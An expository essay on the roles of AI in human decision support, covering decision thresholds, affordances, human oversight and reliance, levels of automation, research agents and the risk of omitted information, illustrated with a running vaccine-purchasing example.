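# The roles of AI in human decisions: collecting information, analysing it, forecasting and explaining

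## Decisions, affordances and oversight

AI decision support is the use of artificial intelligence to help a person choose between courses of action. A radiologist may look at a scan on which software has marked suspect regions. A judge deciding on parole may have a computed score for the prisoner's risk of reoffending, and a health department may run software that monitors for disease outbreaks. In each case, a human decision-maker makes the choice and is responsible for it, while the system does part of the preparatory work. That work falls into four roles: collecting information, analysing it, forecasting what will happen, and explaining an output.

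### A decision in numbers

Decision theory describes a choice by its options, the states of the world that the decision-maker cannot control, a probability for each state, and a payoff for each combination of option and state. For example, a health officer can buy extra vaccine for 1 million, which averts a loss of 5 million if there is an outbreak and has no benefit otherwise.

| | Outbreak | No outbreak |
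|---|---|---|
| Buy | −1 million | −1 million |
| Do not buy | −5 million | 0 |

Buying costs 1 million whether or not there is an outbreak. Not buying costs 5 million if there is one, so if the probability of an outbreak is *p*, the expected loss from not buying is 5*p* million. She should therefore buy when 5*p* is greater than 1, which means when *p* exceeds 0.2. This is her decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. For any cost *C* and averted loss *L*, the threshold is *C*/*L*.

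At a probability of 0.3, going without the vaccine has an expected cost of 1.5 million, so buying it saves half a million on average. At 0.1, the expected cost of going without is only half a million, so buying loses half a million on average. A revised forecast matters to her choice only if it crosses the threshold of 0.2. She would still buy if the forecast moved from 0.3 to 0.6, but a move from 0.19 to 0.21 would reverse her decision. The expected gain from choosing correctly that close to the threshold is just 50,000.

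The threshold depends on the costs and losses, not on the forecast. If an outbreak would cost 10 million, the officer should buy when the forecast probability is above 0.1. An officer who counts deaths as well as money would enter a larger loss in the table and get a lower threshold than a colleague who counts only money, even if both accept the same forecast.

The four roles support her decision at different points. A collecting system gathers daily case counts from clinics and laboratories. An analysing system finds that the new cases cluster in two districts. A forecasting system uses the counts and the clustering to estimate the probability of an outbreak, say 0.3. An explaining system shows her which inputs raised the estimate. She still has to compare it with 0.2 and place the order.

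### Affordance and actualization

Whether a displayed 0.3 helps the officer depends on her as well as on the software. Researchers describe this dependence with the term "affordance", which comes from the study of perception. The psychologist James J. Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), coined the term for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". In one of his examples, a flat, rigid, level surface at knee height affords sitting. The surface's height matters only in relation to the sitter's legs, so a bench that seats an adult may not seat a child.

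Gibson also held that an affordance stays the same when the user's needs change. He argued that a postbox affords posting to any letter-writer in a place with a postal service, even when she has nothing to post. An earlier psychologist, Kurt Koffka, had argued that a postbox invites posting only when a person has a letter to send. People can also get an affordance wrong. For example, a closed glass door affords collision, but a man who mistakes it for an open doorway tries to walk through it.

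Donald Norman brought the word "affordance" into design with his book *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988) and changed its meaning. McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances*, compare the two meanings. For Gibson, an affordance depends on what the actor is able to do, while for Norman it depended on what the user perceives and has learned. In their example, a door with no handle and no flat panel affords opening in Gibson's sense to anyone able to open it, but not in Norman's original sense, because nothing on the door shows which way it moves. Of the 19 papers on human–computer interaction that McGrenere and Ho reviewed, eight followed Gibson, six followed Norman and five followed neither. Norman later accepted part of the blame in *Affordances and Design*, writing that he should have used the term "perceived affordance".

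Research on information systems returned to the idea that affordances are relational, and added goals and organisations. Strong, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *A Theory of Organization-EHR Affordance Actualization*, followed a medical group with about 250 physicians as it introduced electronic health records into its examination rooms. They drew mainly on 110 interviews, held shortly before the launch, about six weeks after it and a year after it. They define an affordance as a potential for behaviour that leads to an immediate, concrete outcome, and say this potential arises from the relation between an artefact and a person with a goal. For each of the eight affordances they found, they list the relevant software features and user characteristics. One affordance is bringing rich information into clinical decisions, which depends equally on features such as medication alerts and on clinicians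 who know how to use the alerts without being overwhelmed by them.

An affordance is only a potential, and Strong and colleagues use "actualization" for what users do to turn it into a result. Physicians in the medical group varied widely in how they did this. One wrote note templates for patients with chronic disease and found that visits became very easy to record. Another, with the same software, was still dictating after a year, because a patient who came in with back pain and then mentioned a rash, heartburn and migraines needed a separate template for each complaint. Actualization also had side effects. A colleague reading notes assembled from many templates could not tell which phrases the author had meant and which had come with the templates.

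Here, an affordance is a possibility for action that a system offers a particular user. Suppose two people see the vaccine forecast of 0.3. A statistician sees that it exceeds the threshold of 0.2 and buys. The second user, who cannot interpret probabilities, takes 0.3 to mean "probably not" because it is below a half, and keeps the money, which costs half a million on average. The same screen lets the statistician compare the forecast with the threshold, but does not offer the second user that affordance.

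Decision support needs a sense of "affordance" that takes account of the user's skills, which Strong and colleagues count among the things that give rise to an affordance. A strict follower of Gibson could object that the tool affords the comparison to both users and one of them merely fails to notice, since McGrenere and Ho stress that affordances in Gibson's sense exist whatever the actor knows or has experienced. But someone who hasn't noticed a hidden door can still open it by leaning on it. The second user can't weigh 0.3 against 0.2 by accident in this way, because the weighing is itself the action and he lacks the ability to perform it.

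Affordances can also vary by degree. McGrenere and Ho cite the psychologist Warren, who divided the height of a stair by the length of the climber's leg. He found one ratio at which climbing takes the least energy and another above which nobody can climb on two legs. Skill with probabilities also varies by degree. A user may know how to use a single figure of 0.3 but not a range from 0.1 to 0.4, which includes values on both sides of the threshold.

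The definition is useful when a tool fails to help, because it separates causes that need different remedies. If the software puts the probability three menus down, the affordance exists but the user does not see it, and a better screen will fix that. A user who cannot interpret the number needs training or another form of output. If the statistician reads 0.3 and then repeats last year's order out of habit, she had the affordance but did not actualize it, and neither the screen nor her skill is at fault.

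### Human oversight

The officer's skill determines what she can do with a forecast. Oversight concerns whether anything happens without her, which depends on her place in the procedure.

Human oversight is the assigned task of monitoring an AI system, with enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to name the people who will do it, train them and give them a place in its structure. Monitoring means observing the system's behaviour against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervening may mean correcting one output, halting the process, passing a case to someone more senior or retraining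 the system.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task layer from an oversight layer. In their example of brain scans, the task layer includes the software that flags a possible bleed and the radiologists who use it to diagnose patients. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who monitors whether the software is becoming less accurate. In the vaccine case, the health officer and her forecasting tool belong to the task layer, while a colleague who reviews the forecasts every month and can suspend the tool belongs to the oversight layer.

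Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a sharper boundary between being "in the loop" and "on the loop", based on a person's causal role in producing the output. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce an effective output without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default and she can prevent, change or override them from outside. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

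Two purchasing procedures show the difference. In the first, the vaccine order goes out only when the officer signs it, so if she falls ill, the department buys nothing. In the second, the software places the order by itself whenever the forecast exceeds 0.2, and the officer has a day to cancel, so if she falls ill, the purchase goes through. She can stop a bad order under either procedure, but only the first makes her approval a necessary step in the purchase.

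For Baum and Laux, an overseer must have systematic preparation and be in a position to monitor consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce the risks from the AI system substantially. Someone can be a necessary link in a process without being an overseer in this sense. An official who must click "approve" before every order is fully in the loop, because no order can leave without him. But if he clicks each time without reading, he does none of what Baum and Laux require, and a timer that approved each order after ten seconds would let through the same purchases.

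The opposite case is an overseer who watches closely but never touches the controls because she finds nothing wrong. Her watching changes none of the orders, but Baum and Laux still consider it much of what makes oversight effective, because she would have stopped any defective order. A log of clicks would show hundreds of actions by the official and none by the overseer, so the number of human actions is a poor measure of protection.

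Whether a person is inside or outside a process also depends on where one draws its boundary. The officer who signs orders is part of the purchasing process, but the forecast may update every night without her, so she is outside the forecasting process. One person can hold both positions within a single job. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, overrides its errors and reports a pattern of errors to others. Baum and Laux, who are also among the co-authors of *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept such double roles but see a conflict in them, because taking part in a process builds familiarity with it and may weaken the critical distance that oversight needs.

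Their scheme seems least convincing for a conscientious approver who studies every order, knows the tool's weaknesses and refuses bad orders. She seems to oversee the tool through those approvals and refusals. Baum and Laux would reply that she fills two roles at once. That distinction may be little more than labelling, but it matters in practice because an organisation that has installed an approval step still has to find out whether the person at that step is able to judge.

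### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

A person who does judge can still rely on a system too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure this behaviour, gives the usual definitions, in which overreliance is accepting a wrong AI output and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. The officer over-relies if a laboratory uploads the same batch of cases twice, the forecast rises to 0.35 when clean data would have given 0.1, and she buys. She under-relies if sound data give 0.4 in another year and she refuses to buy because the last alarm came to nothing.

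To measure reliance, researchers need cases in which the person and the system disagree. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the level of reliance as a conditional probability:

Pr[*a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ]

Here *a* is the final choice, *y*ᴬᴵ the system's recommendation and *y*ᴴ the human's. If the officer and the tool disagree on 20 occasions and she follows the tool on 15 of them, her reliance is 0.75. The formula leaves out occasions when they agree, because nobody can tell whose recommendation she followed. It cannot score the official who clicks "approve" without reading, because he has no recommendation of his own to enter as *y*ᴴ.

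A reliance of 0.75 may be too high or too low, depending on whether the person or the AI was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore sorts disagreements by the person's first decision, the quality of the advice and what the person did next. An officer who was right but changes her mind after wrong advice has over-relied. If she was wrong and rejects correct advice, she has under-relied, which the paper calls "incorrect self-reliance". She does well when she rejects wrong advice or accepts correct advice.

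Sorting of this kind needs a clear sense of "right" and "wrong", which a probability does not easily provide. If the tool puts the risk of an outbreak at 0.3, the officer buys and no outbreak comes, that does not mean either of them was wrong, since good forecasts of 0.3 end without an outbreak seven times in ten. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two ways of grading reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted advice that turned out correct and rejected advice that turned out incorrect. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if she deferred to the system when it could be expected to perform better than she would. The paper criticises grading by outcome because the result depends partly on chance. This criticism is decisive for forecasts, because an officer graded by outcomes would learn to regret most of her sound purchases.

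Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence oneself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists it among the biases that lead people to rely on AI inappropriately. It is a habit that makes overreliance more likely in particular cases. For example, the officer's screen may have shown no alert for two weeks while letters from three clinics, each reporting unusual cases, lie unopened on her desk because she assumes the system would have raised an alert if anything were wrong. If no outbreak follows, ignoring the letters will have done no harm, and she will have no reason to open them next time.

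## The four roles and the older model of stages

Dividing a system's work into roles helps to locate faults. The officer who leaves three letters unopened misses the unusual cases because her system never collected them. If the clinics had filed the cases electronically and the software had failed to connect them, she would still miss them, but the fault would lie in the analysis, and her department would have to repair a different part of the system. The division into collecting, analysing, forecasting and explaining is recent, and it only partly matches an older one that engineers use for automation in general.

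### A review with 47 rows

Bao, Gong and Yang (2023), in *A Literature Review of Human–AI Synergy in Decision Making*, identified the four roles by reviewing research they considered fragmented. They organised it with affordance actualization theory, which Strong and colleagues had used for health records. Their framework has three themes: what AI systems enable a decision-maker to do, how people and systems share different decision tasks, and what outcomes follow.

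The first theme covers four affordances: automated information collecting and updating, information processing and analysing, forecasting together with decision-making assistance, and providing explanations. The second covers ways of working that centre on the AI, on the human, or on the synergy between them. The outcomes include trust, transparency and performance.

Here, collecting means bringing in facts from outside and keeping them current. Analysing means drawing a conclusion about the past or present from facts already available. Forecasting means estimating something that has not happened yet, and explaining means giving reasons for one of the system's own outputs.

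The table in *A Literature Review of Human–AI Synergy in Decision Making* has 47 rows, each listing a decision task, a type of AI system and the outcomes of interest. The number of separate studies may be slightly lower, because one row, on hiring and firing employees, has the reference number of a general AI textbook, and another row covers the same task.

Some of the tasks are professional decisions, such as diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, underwriting loans, assessing the risk of reoffending and predicting which water pipes will fail. Many other tasks are not of this kind. Thirteen rows list a robot as the system, with tasks such as clearing a table, opening medicine bottles and directing visitors around a campus. Other rows list classifiers that help people tell species apart, or a recommender that helps them make a meal lower in carbohydrates. One row lists a text chatbot, and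 none lists a large language model. Fifteen rows include some form of trust among the outcomes, so a good part of this research examined how people felt about a system as well as whether they decided better with it.

Studies like these are reasonable evidence that AI systems fill the four roles, but much weaker evidence that the list is complete or that the roles remain distinct in a language model that can search, summarise and estimate in one reply. The sample is also small. *In the Shadow of Judgment*, a systematic review of research on human–AI decision-making from 2016 to 2024, covers 1,493 articles. It sorts them differently, by type of contribution, field of application and level of decision, and still describes the literature as fragmented and its concepts as ambiguous.

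### Stages and levels of automation

The older model of stages comes from research on how people work with automated machinery. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Their paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguishes four classes of function: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Researchers call these stages of automation because they follow the steps by which a person takes in information, works on it, chooses and acts.

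Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between stages of the same system. In the officer's department, acquisition and analysis might be highly automated, with case counts arriving automatically every night and software looking for clusters in them. Selection and implementation could remain manual, with the officer choosing whether to buy and a clerk telephoning the supplier.

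Sheridan and Verplank described the best-known scale of levels in 1978, before the stages were proposed. Its ten levels run from human control to full automation. In the version that Parasuraman and colleagues adopted, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a complete set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for the person, and the levels differ mainly in whether it informs them afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

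The two purchasing procedures for vaccine fit this scale closely. Software that needs the officer's signature works at level 5, and software that gives her a day to cancel works at level 6. Baum and Laux's boundary between being in the loop and being on the loop therefore falls between levels 5 and 6. A small change in procedure can move a department across it, such as a decision to send orders out by default during the holidays.

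Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging each type and level of automation first by its consequences for human performance, and then by criteria such as its reliability and the harm that the resulting decisions could do. They did not assume that a higher level is better, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can give them new work in coordinating with the machine. For example, when clinics' counts arrive automatically, the officer no longer has to ring the clinics, but she has to know that a zero on her screen can mean either no cases or a broken connection.

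### How the two divisions differ

The roles and the stages line up as follows.

| Role in Bao and colleagues | Nearest stage in Parasuraman and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Collecting and updating information | Information acquisition |
| Processing and analysing information | Information analysis |
| Forecasting, with decision assistance | Information analysis for the forecast; decision and action selection for the assistance |
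| Providing explanations | None |
| None | Action implementation |

Only collecting has a close counterpart in the older model. Prediction has no stage of its own there and counts as information analysis. This grouping is defensible because extending a curve of infections from Monday to Friday uses the same data as fitting the curve up to Monday, and often the same formula. For the decision-maker, however, the two results differ in whether she can check them now. The officer can open the case records today and see whether the new cases cluster in two districts, but she cannot learn from any record today whether an outbreak will come. Treating forecasting as a separate role makes this difference clear.

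Machine-learning researchers use the word "prediction" for almost any output about a case that is new to the model, so the word doesn't reliably show whether a model is analysing or forecasting. Two of the studies that Bao and colleagues reviewed are about detecting deception, and the title of one refers to the models' "predictions". But a text is already deceptive or honest when the model receives it, so under the definitions here the model is analysing. A score for a prisoner's risk of reoffending is a forecast, because it is about what the prisoner will do later.

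The older model has no stage for explanation because its stages are steps that a person would take without a machine. A person who has done her own analysis does not need anyone to explain it to her, but she does need an explanation when a machine has done it for her. An explanation can be classified as information for the officer to acquire, which would fit it into the four stages, but this hides the fact that it describes the software. It might state, for instance, that a particular case count raised the estimate, whereas the count itself describes the clinics. Explanation has also been studied a good deal, with six of the 47 rows in the review listing explainable AI as the system.

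The older model separates working something out from choosing, but Bao and colleagues put forecasting and decision assistance under one heading. Combining them can hide a judgement about values. Suppose the officer's software displays "buy" instead of 0.3. That is good advice for her, because her threshold is 0.2. In a neighbouring department the vaccine also costs 1 million but would avert a loss of only 2.5 million, so the threshold is 0.4 and the same forecast is a reason not to buy. If the software displays "buy" in both departments, it has applied a ratio of costs to losses that is wrong for one of them, and neither officer can see which ratio it used. Forecasting therefore means only the estimate here, and a recommendation belongs to the stage of decision and action selection.

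The last row of the table shows that the four affordances omit action implementation, which the older model includes. A taxonomy of decision support can reasonably leave it out, since the person is supposed to act. But the omission is odd here because more than a quarter of the systems in the review are robots, and a robot that opens a medicine bottle is carrying out an action.

Stages also differ from roles in kind, because a stage describes only the machine. The statistician and the man who reads 0.3 as "probably not" have software with identical levels at every stage, but they can do different things with it.

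### Three boundary cases

The four roles are easier to tell apart in single statements than in whole products, such as a report or a list, where they overlap.

Suppose ten clinics each send the officer a weekly report and a language model condenses the reports into a paragraph. Fetching the reports is collecting, and a paragraph of sentences copied from them would still be close to collecting, because she can trace each sentence to one report. If the model writes that cases are rising in the north and no single clinic reported this, it has compared the reports and drawn a conclusion, which is analysis. If it adds that the rise will probably continue, that is a forecast. She would have to check each kind of statement differently, although all three are written in the same confident prose.

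A summary can also omit important information that the system collected. Suppose nine of the reports describe an ordinary week and the tenth mentions three patients with an unfamiliar rash. A summary describing an ordinary week is accurate for nine of the ten clinics, but an officer who reads only that summary never learns of the rash, just as if the tenth report had never arrived.

A diagnosis is usually a form of analysis, because it names a condition that the patient already has. But diagnostic software often gives a probability, and a 0.3 probability of pneumonia resembles a 0.3 probability of an outbreak. The doctor can also compare it with a threshold for treatment, as the officer compares hers with a threshold for buying. They differ in how they can reduce the uncertainty. The doctor can order another test that may settle the question that afternoon, whereas the officer can improve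 her estimate but has to wait to find out whether there is an outbreak. Some diagnostic terms also contain a forecast. A doctor who records that an illness is terminal is making a claim about the future, which can turn out wrong even if every present finding is correct.

The role of explaining covers reasons for the system's output, such as a highlighted patch on the X-ray that led the software to report pneumonia. A diagnosis of pneumonia falls outside this role because it explains the patient's fever, not the software's output. Software can account well for the fever and still give the doctor no way to tell why it chose pneumonia over another infection.

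Two ranked lists of options can look alike but serve different purposes. For example, the officer might have three districts to protect and enough money for only one. Vaccine costs the same in each district, and these are the figures without it.

| District | Probability of an outbreak | Loss if it comes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.30 | 5 million | 1.5 million |
| South | 0.25 | 8 million | 2 million |
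| East | 0.10 | 4 million | 0.4 million |

Software that sorts the districts by probability puts the north first, and its list is only the forecasts in order. Sorting by expected loss puts the south first, but it requires a figure for how bad an outbreak would be in each place. If that figure includes deaths, someone has had to decide how to count them. The second list is therefore already partly a choice, even if the officer can still pick any district on it.

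A ranked list does not fit neatly into the ten levels either. It offers every option, like level 2, but someone who reads from the top will treat it much like the single suggestion of level 4. The list fits better in Bao and colleagues' combined category, which covers both the forecast and the assistance. Because the category combines the two, it does not separate lists sorted by probability from lists sorted by expected loss.

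### Automation and human control

The stages and levels measure how much the machine does and treat the rest as the person's share. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman considers this a mistake. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that the ten levels put human control and automation at opposite ends of one line, so that adding automation seems to require taking away control. He grants that the four stages refined the scale, but thinks they kept its underlying message that full automation is the goal. He also quotes Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected".

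Shneiderman proposes replacing the line with two axes, one for automation and one for human control. An airbag has high automation and low control, because a crash leaves no time for anyone to intervene. Playing the piano has low automation and high control, and a mousetrap is low on both. For complicated tasks that designers do not fully understand, he recommends aiming high on both axes. His example is a phone camera, which sets the focus and aperture automatically while the user frames the picture, previews it and can touch the screen to move the focus.

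A system can have too much automation or too much human control. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the MCAS flight-control system of the Boeing 737 MAX, which depended on a single sensor. Its designers believed it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and pilots received no training in overriding it. Excessive human control allows people to make deadly mistakes, so aircraft have a guard that stops a pilot from engaging reverse thrust until the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground.

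Shneiderman's most detailed example is a device that gives pain medication to hospital patients, which he describes in four designs. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount and is low on both axes. An automated version adjusts the dose to the time of day and body readings, but its sensors cannot measure the patient's pain. In a third design, the patient squeezes a trigger to control the dose and its frequency, and a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses guards against an overdose. The design he prefers keeps the trigger but uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, gives patients an explanation of why limits matter, and lets a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of devices.

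This example supports him less than he suggests. In the preferred design the patient still decides when to ask for medication, but the machine chooses the dose, which she chose in the manual version. She loses some of that control and gains information and protection. The older model can describe this exchange quite well, as more automation at the decision selection stage. The charge that the four stages promote full automation also seems unfair to Parasuraman and colleagues, who set out to help designers decide how much to automate and allowed for different levels of automation at each stage.

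Shneiderman's thermostat is a better argument. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, decides whether heat is needed and switches the boiler on, so it is highly automated at all four stages. Yet the resident has the control that matters to her, because she chooses the temperature, and choosing a goal is not one of the four stages. The vaccine case has the same gap if the software places orders whenever the forecast passes a threshold. The level of automation at every stage is the same whether the officer sets the threshold or the supplier has fixed it at 0.2, but the officer can make the software take account of her department's costs and losses only if she sets the threshold.

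The engineer David Kaber questioned the assumptions behind frameworks of stages and levels in a journal's special issue, which EE World covered in *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Wickens (2017), one of the model's originators, replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can answer some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. His defence relies on the degree of automation, a measure that rises when a machine takes over a later stage or handles a stage more fully. In the model, a higher degree of automation gives more help while the machine works but causes more trouble when it fails.

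We can see how far this measure can rank systems by writing each system as four levels, one per stage, on a scale from 1 to 10. Suppose system A gathers and analyses case data but leaves the rest to the officer, with levels (8, 6, 1, 1). System B gathers and analyses data at the same levels but also places orders that the officer can veto, with levels (8, 6, 6, 6). B matches A at the first two stages and is more automated at the last two, so it has the higher degree of automation by any reasonable standard. A department that moves from A to B can expect less opportunity to catch a bad forecast before it costs money.

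System C takes figures that a clerk types in, does little analysis and suggests a purchase. Its levels are (2, 2, 4, 1), so it is less automated than A at the first two stages and more automated at selection. A and C can be ranked by degree of automation only if someone decides how much each stage should count. That decision depends on how serious an error at each stage would be and how reliable the automation is, which are the secondary criteria that Parasuraman and colleagues named in 2000. If the clerk is careful and the suggestions are poor, C is riskier than A, even though the machine does less of the work.

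## Collecting and updating information

Errors in collecting information carry over into every other role, because software can only analyse or forecast from the reports it has. In the health officer's department, the system searches for reports that might relate to an outbreak, filters out those that look irrelevant, ranks the rest, raises an alert when one looks urgent, and updates the collection as new reports come in.

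A report can get lost at any of these points. A search of electronic records misses reports from a clinic that still sends letters. A filter may discard a report because a nurse wrote "spots" and the software looks for "rash". An officer who reads only the first ten ranked reports won't see the one in sixtieth place, even though ranking discards nothing. When a nightly refresh fails, yesterday's counts stay on the screen and look just like today's.

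The rules behind a search can also change without the user noticing. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries on Google in 2024 and 2025. Google showed AI-written answers for 1% of the queries about Covid in 2024 and 66% in 2025. These answers linked less often to little-visited websites than ordinary results did, and their content varied less. An officer who typed the same words in both years could therefore have received a different selection of sources.

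### From a question to a cited answer

An officer can now hand much of this work to a research agent. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps and chooses the steps itself. A research agent is an AI agent that uses search tools to produce a long report with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) contrasts such agents with search-augmented language models, which run a single query and answer from the results.

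Suppose the officer asks whether neighbouring regions have seen an unfamiliar rash. The agent typically splits her question into narrower ones and turns each into search queries. For each query, a search index returns a ranked list of pages, with titles and short extracts. The agent reads some of these pages and often writes new queries using terms from them. When it stops searching, it writes a report and attaches links to its claims.

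An agent can miss a useful source because the index doesn't list it, or because the agent doesn't open it when it is listed. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) counts these two failures separately over 540 questions, each with a target source. The researchers had added the targets to the search environment, yet the agent tried to open the target on only 191 questions with one search method and 199 with another. The officer can't tell from a finished report which failure occurred, since the source is absent either way.

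### AutoAnalysis step by step

Most commercial agents reveal little about what they discard. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a research pipeline that reveals more. The pipeline maintains a meta-analysis, a statistical synthesis of many studies, on how people perform with generative AI compared with people or AI alone. AI agents do the work at almost every stage.

The researchers began in June 2026 by searching two databases for abstracts that combined terms for people, generative AI, collaboration and experiments. After adding the studies covered by twelve existing reviews and removing duplicates, they had 1,759 records. When a paper passes full review, an agent then uses OpenAlex, an open index of research, to retrieve the paper's references and the papers that cite it.

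By October 26, 2026, this process had yielded 15,495 records. A screening agent read their titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. A reviewing agent looked for a readable copy of each, compared the full text with the eligibility criteria and kept 420. An extracting agent took 1,955 effect sizes (standardised measures of the difference between two conditions) from these papers.

The pipeline repeats its search on a schedule and uses each newly included paper as a starting point for the next round. If it wrongly rejects a paper, the meta-analysis loses that paper's results, and the search never follows its citations to related work. The pipeline also compares the papers it finds with every record it already holds, so a paper it has rejected does not come back as new.

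Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers by hand at each of the screening, full review and extraction steps. They call this "a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study", because the samples were small and they did the checking themselves. They also had an agent built on another company's model re-examine 30 papers at each step. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the review decisions, and all the review disagreements involved papers whose full text it could not get. It found no errors in the extracted means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

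These checks don't cover the search itself. The database search returned a paper only if its abstract contained "human", "participant" or the plural of either, so it would have missed an experiment whose abstract calls its participants only "physicians". Following citations may recover such a paper, but only if a chain of citations connects it to one the pipeline has included. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can miss eligible studies and call for larger independent audits to count the missed ones.

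### Omitted sources

A single missing report can reverse the officer's decision, whereas one missing paper among hundreds may barely change an average. Suppose she puts the probability of an outbreak at 0.15. Her threshold for buying vaccine is 0.2, so she does not intend to buy any. Then a clinic reports several patients with an unfamiliar rash. Records from past years show that a clinic sends such a report in 60% of the years when an outbreak is coming and in 20% of other years, so the report is three times as likely before an outbreak.

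Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds of an outbreak by this ratio:

- Odds before the report: 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.176
- Odds after the report: 0.176 × 3 ≈ 0.529
- Probability after the report: 0.529 / 1.529 ≈ 0.35

She should now buy the vaccine. At a probability of 0.35, going without it has an expected cost of about 1.73 million, so buying it for 1 million saves about 730,000 on average.

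If the filter drops the clinic's report, the screen still shows 0.15, as it would in a week with no clinic reports. Every statement on the screen may be correct, and the forecasting software may have handled its inputs properly. She decides against buying and has no reason to look further.

A wrong claim is easier to deal with than an omission because it gives the officer something to check and usually a place to check it. If the screen shows thirty patients with a rash and the clinic saw three, she can ring the clinic and ask. Experts who evaluated answers to scholarly questions for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) likewise feared that users would not know when a system had ignored an important paper or section unless they had read the material closely themselves.

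AI systems that review other systems' work also detect omissions less reliably than wrong claims. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made flawed copies of notes from medical consultations, removing a fact from some and adding or altering one in others. They measured how often an AI reviewer with the transcript scored the flawed copy below the original, where a rate of 0.5 is no better than chance. Across eight reviewer designs, the rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for missing ones.

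People can sometimes notice omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians who reviewed such notes caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But a reviewer of a medical note can have a complete original to compare it with, while the officer has no complete record of what happened in her region that week. She can notice a gap only if she already knows what should be there. For instance, if she knows that ten clinics report every Monday, she can notice that only nine reports have arrived.

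### Following alerts and trusting silence

A filter can miss a relevant item, or it can raise a false alarm by passing on an irrelevant item as important. Making the filter stricter usually reduces false alarms but increases misses. The officer may complain to the supplier about false alarms because they take up her time, but she can't complain about a report she never saw. A supplier who adjusts the filter in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it too strict.

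Automation bias includes both acting on a false alarm without opening the report behind it and assuming that nothing has happened because there was no alert. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that researchers often describe overreliance as an error of commission, which fits the first case better than the second. They also point out that people in conversation draw conclusions from what the other party leaves out. If a chatbot's fluent account of the week doesn't mention a rash, readers may therefore conclude that there wasn't one.

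It is sometimes right to trust silence, because the absence of a report from a reliable system is evidence. Suppose that in another year the officer's estimate starts at 0.3, so she plans to buy, and no report of a rash appears on her screen. If the filter passes on every such report, the probability of seeing none is 0.4 when an outbreak is coming and 0.8 when it isn't. Her estimate should fall to about 0.18, and she should cancel the purchase.

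Now suppose the filter drops half of these reports. The probability of seeing no report is then 0.7 if an outbreak is coming and 0.9 if it isn't, so her estimate should fall only to 0.25, and she should still buy. An empty screen looks the same whether or not the filter drops reports, so she needs to know how often it misses them before she can interpret one.

The same figures can be used to estimate the cost of missed reports. With a starting estimate of 0.15, a clinic sends the report in 26% of years, and acting on it saves about 730,000 on average. A filter that passes on every report is therefore worth about 190,000 a year to her department, and one that drops half of them is worth about 95,000. The lost 95,000 will appear in the accounts as part of the damage from outbreaks that seemed to come without warning, rather than as a cost of the filter.

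### How people use AI search

There is clearer experimental evidence on whether people notice wrong answers that they could check. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose delivery vehicles. Each person compared five pairs of SUVs and picked the one in each pair with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5. The tool replied in prose from the model's own knowledge because developers had no access to search-connected models when the experiment ran in spring 2023.

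People with the AI tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for those with ordinary search. On the four easy pairs, the two groups did about equally well, with 95% and 92% correct. The researchers had picked the fifth pair because the model tended to give the wrong cargo space for one of the vehicles, mixing up the figures for seats up and seats down. On this pair, 93% of the people with ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool.

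The records of their queries show why. Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 made only one query on the last pair, and 23 of these received a wrong answer and chose the wrong vehicle. All 11 people who made four or more queries received accurate figures and chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong answer tried to check it with another query. Afterwards, the two groups rated their results as about equally reliable.

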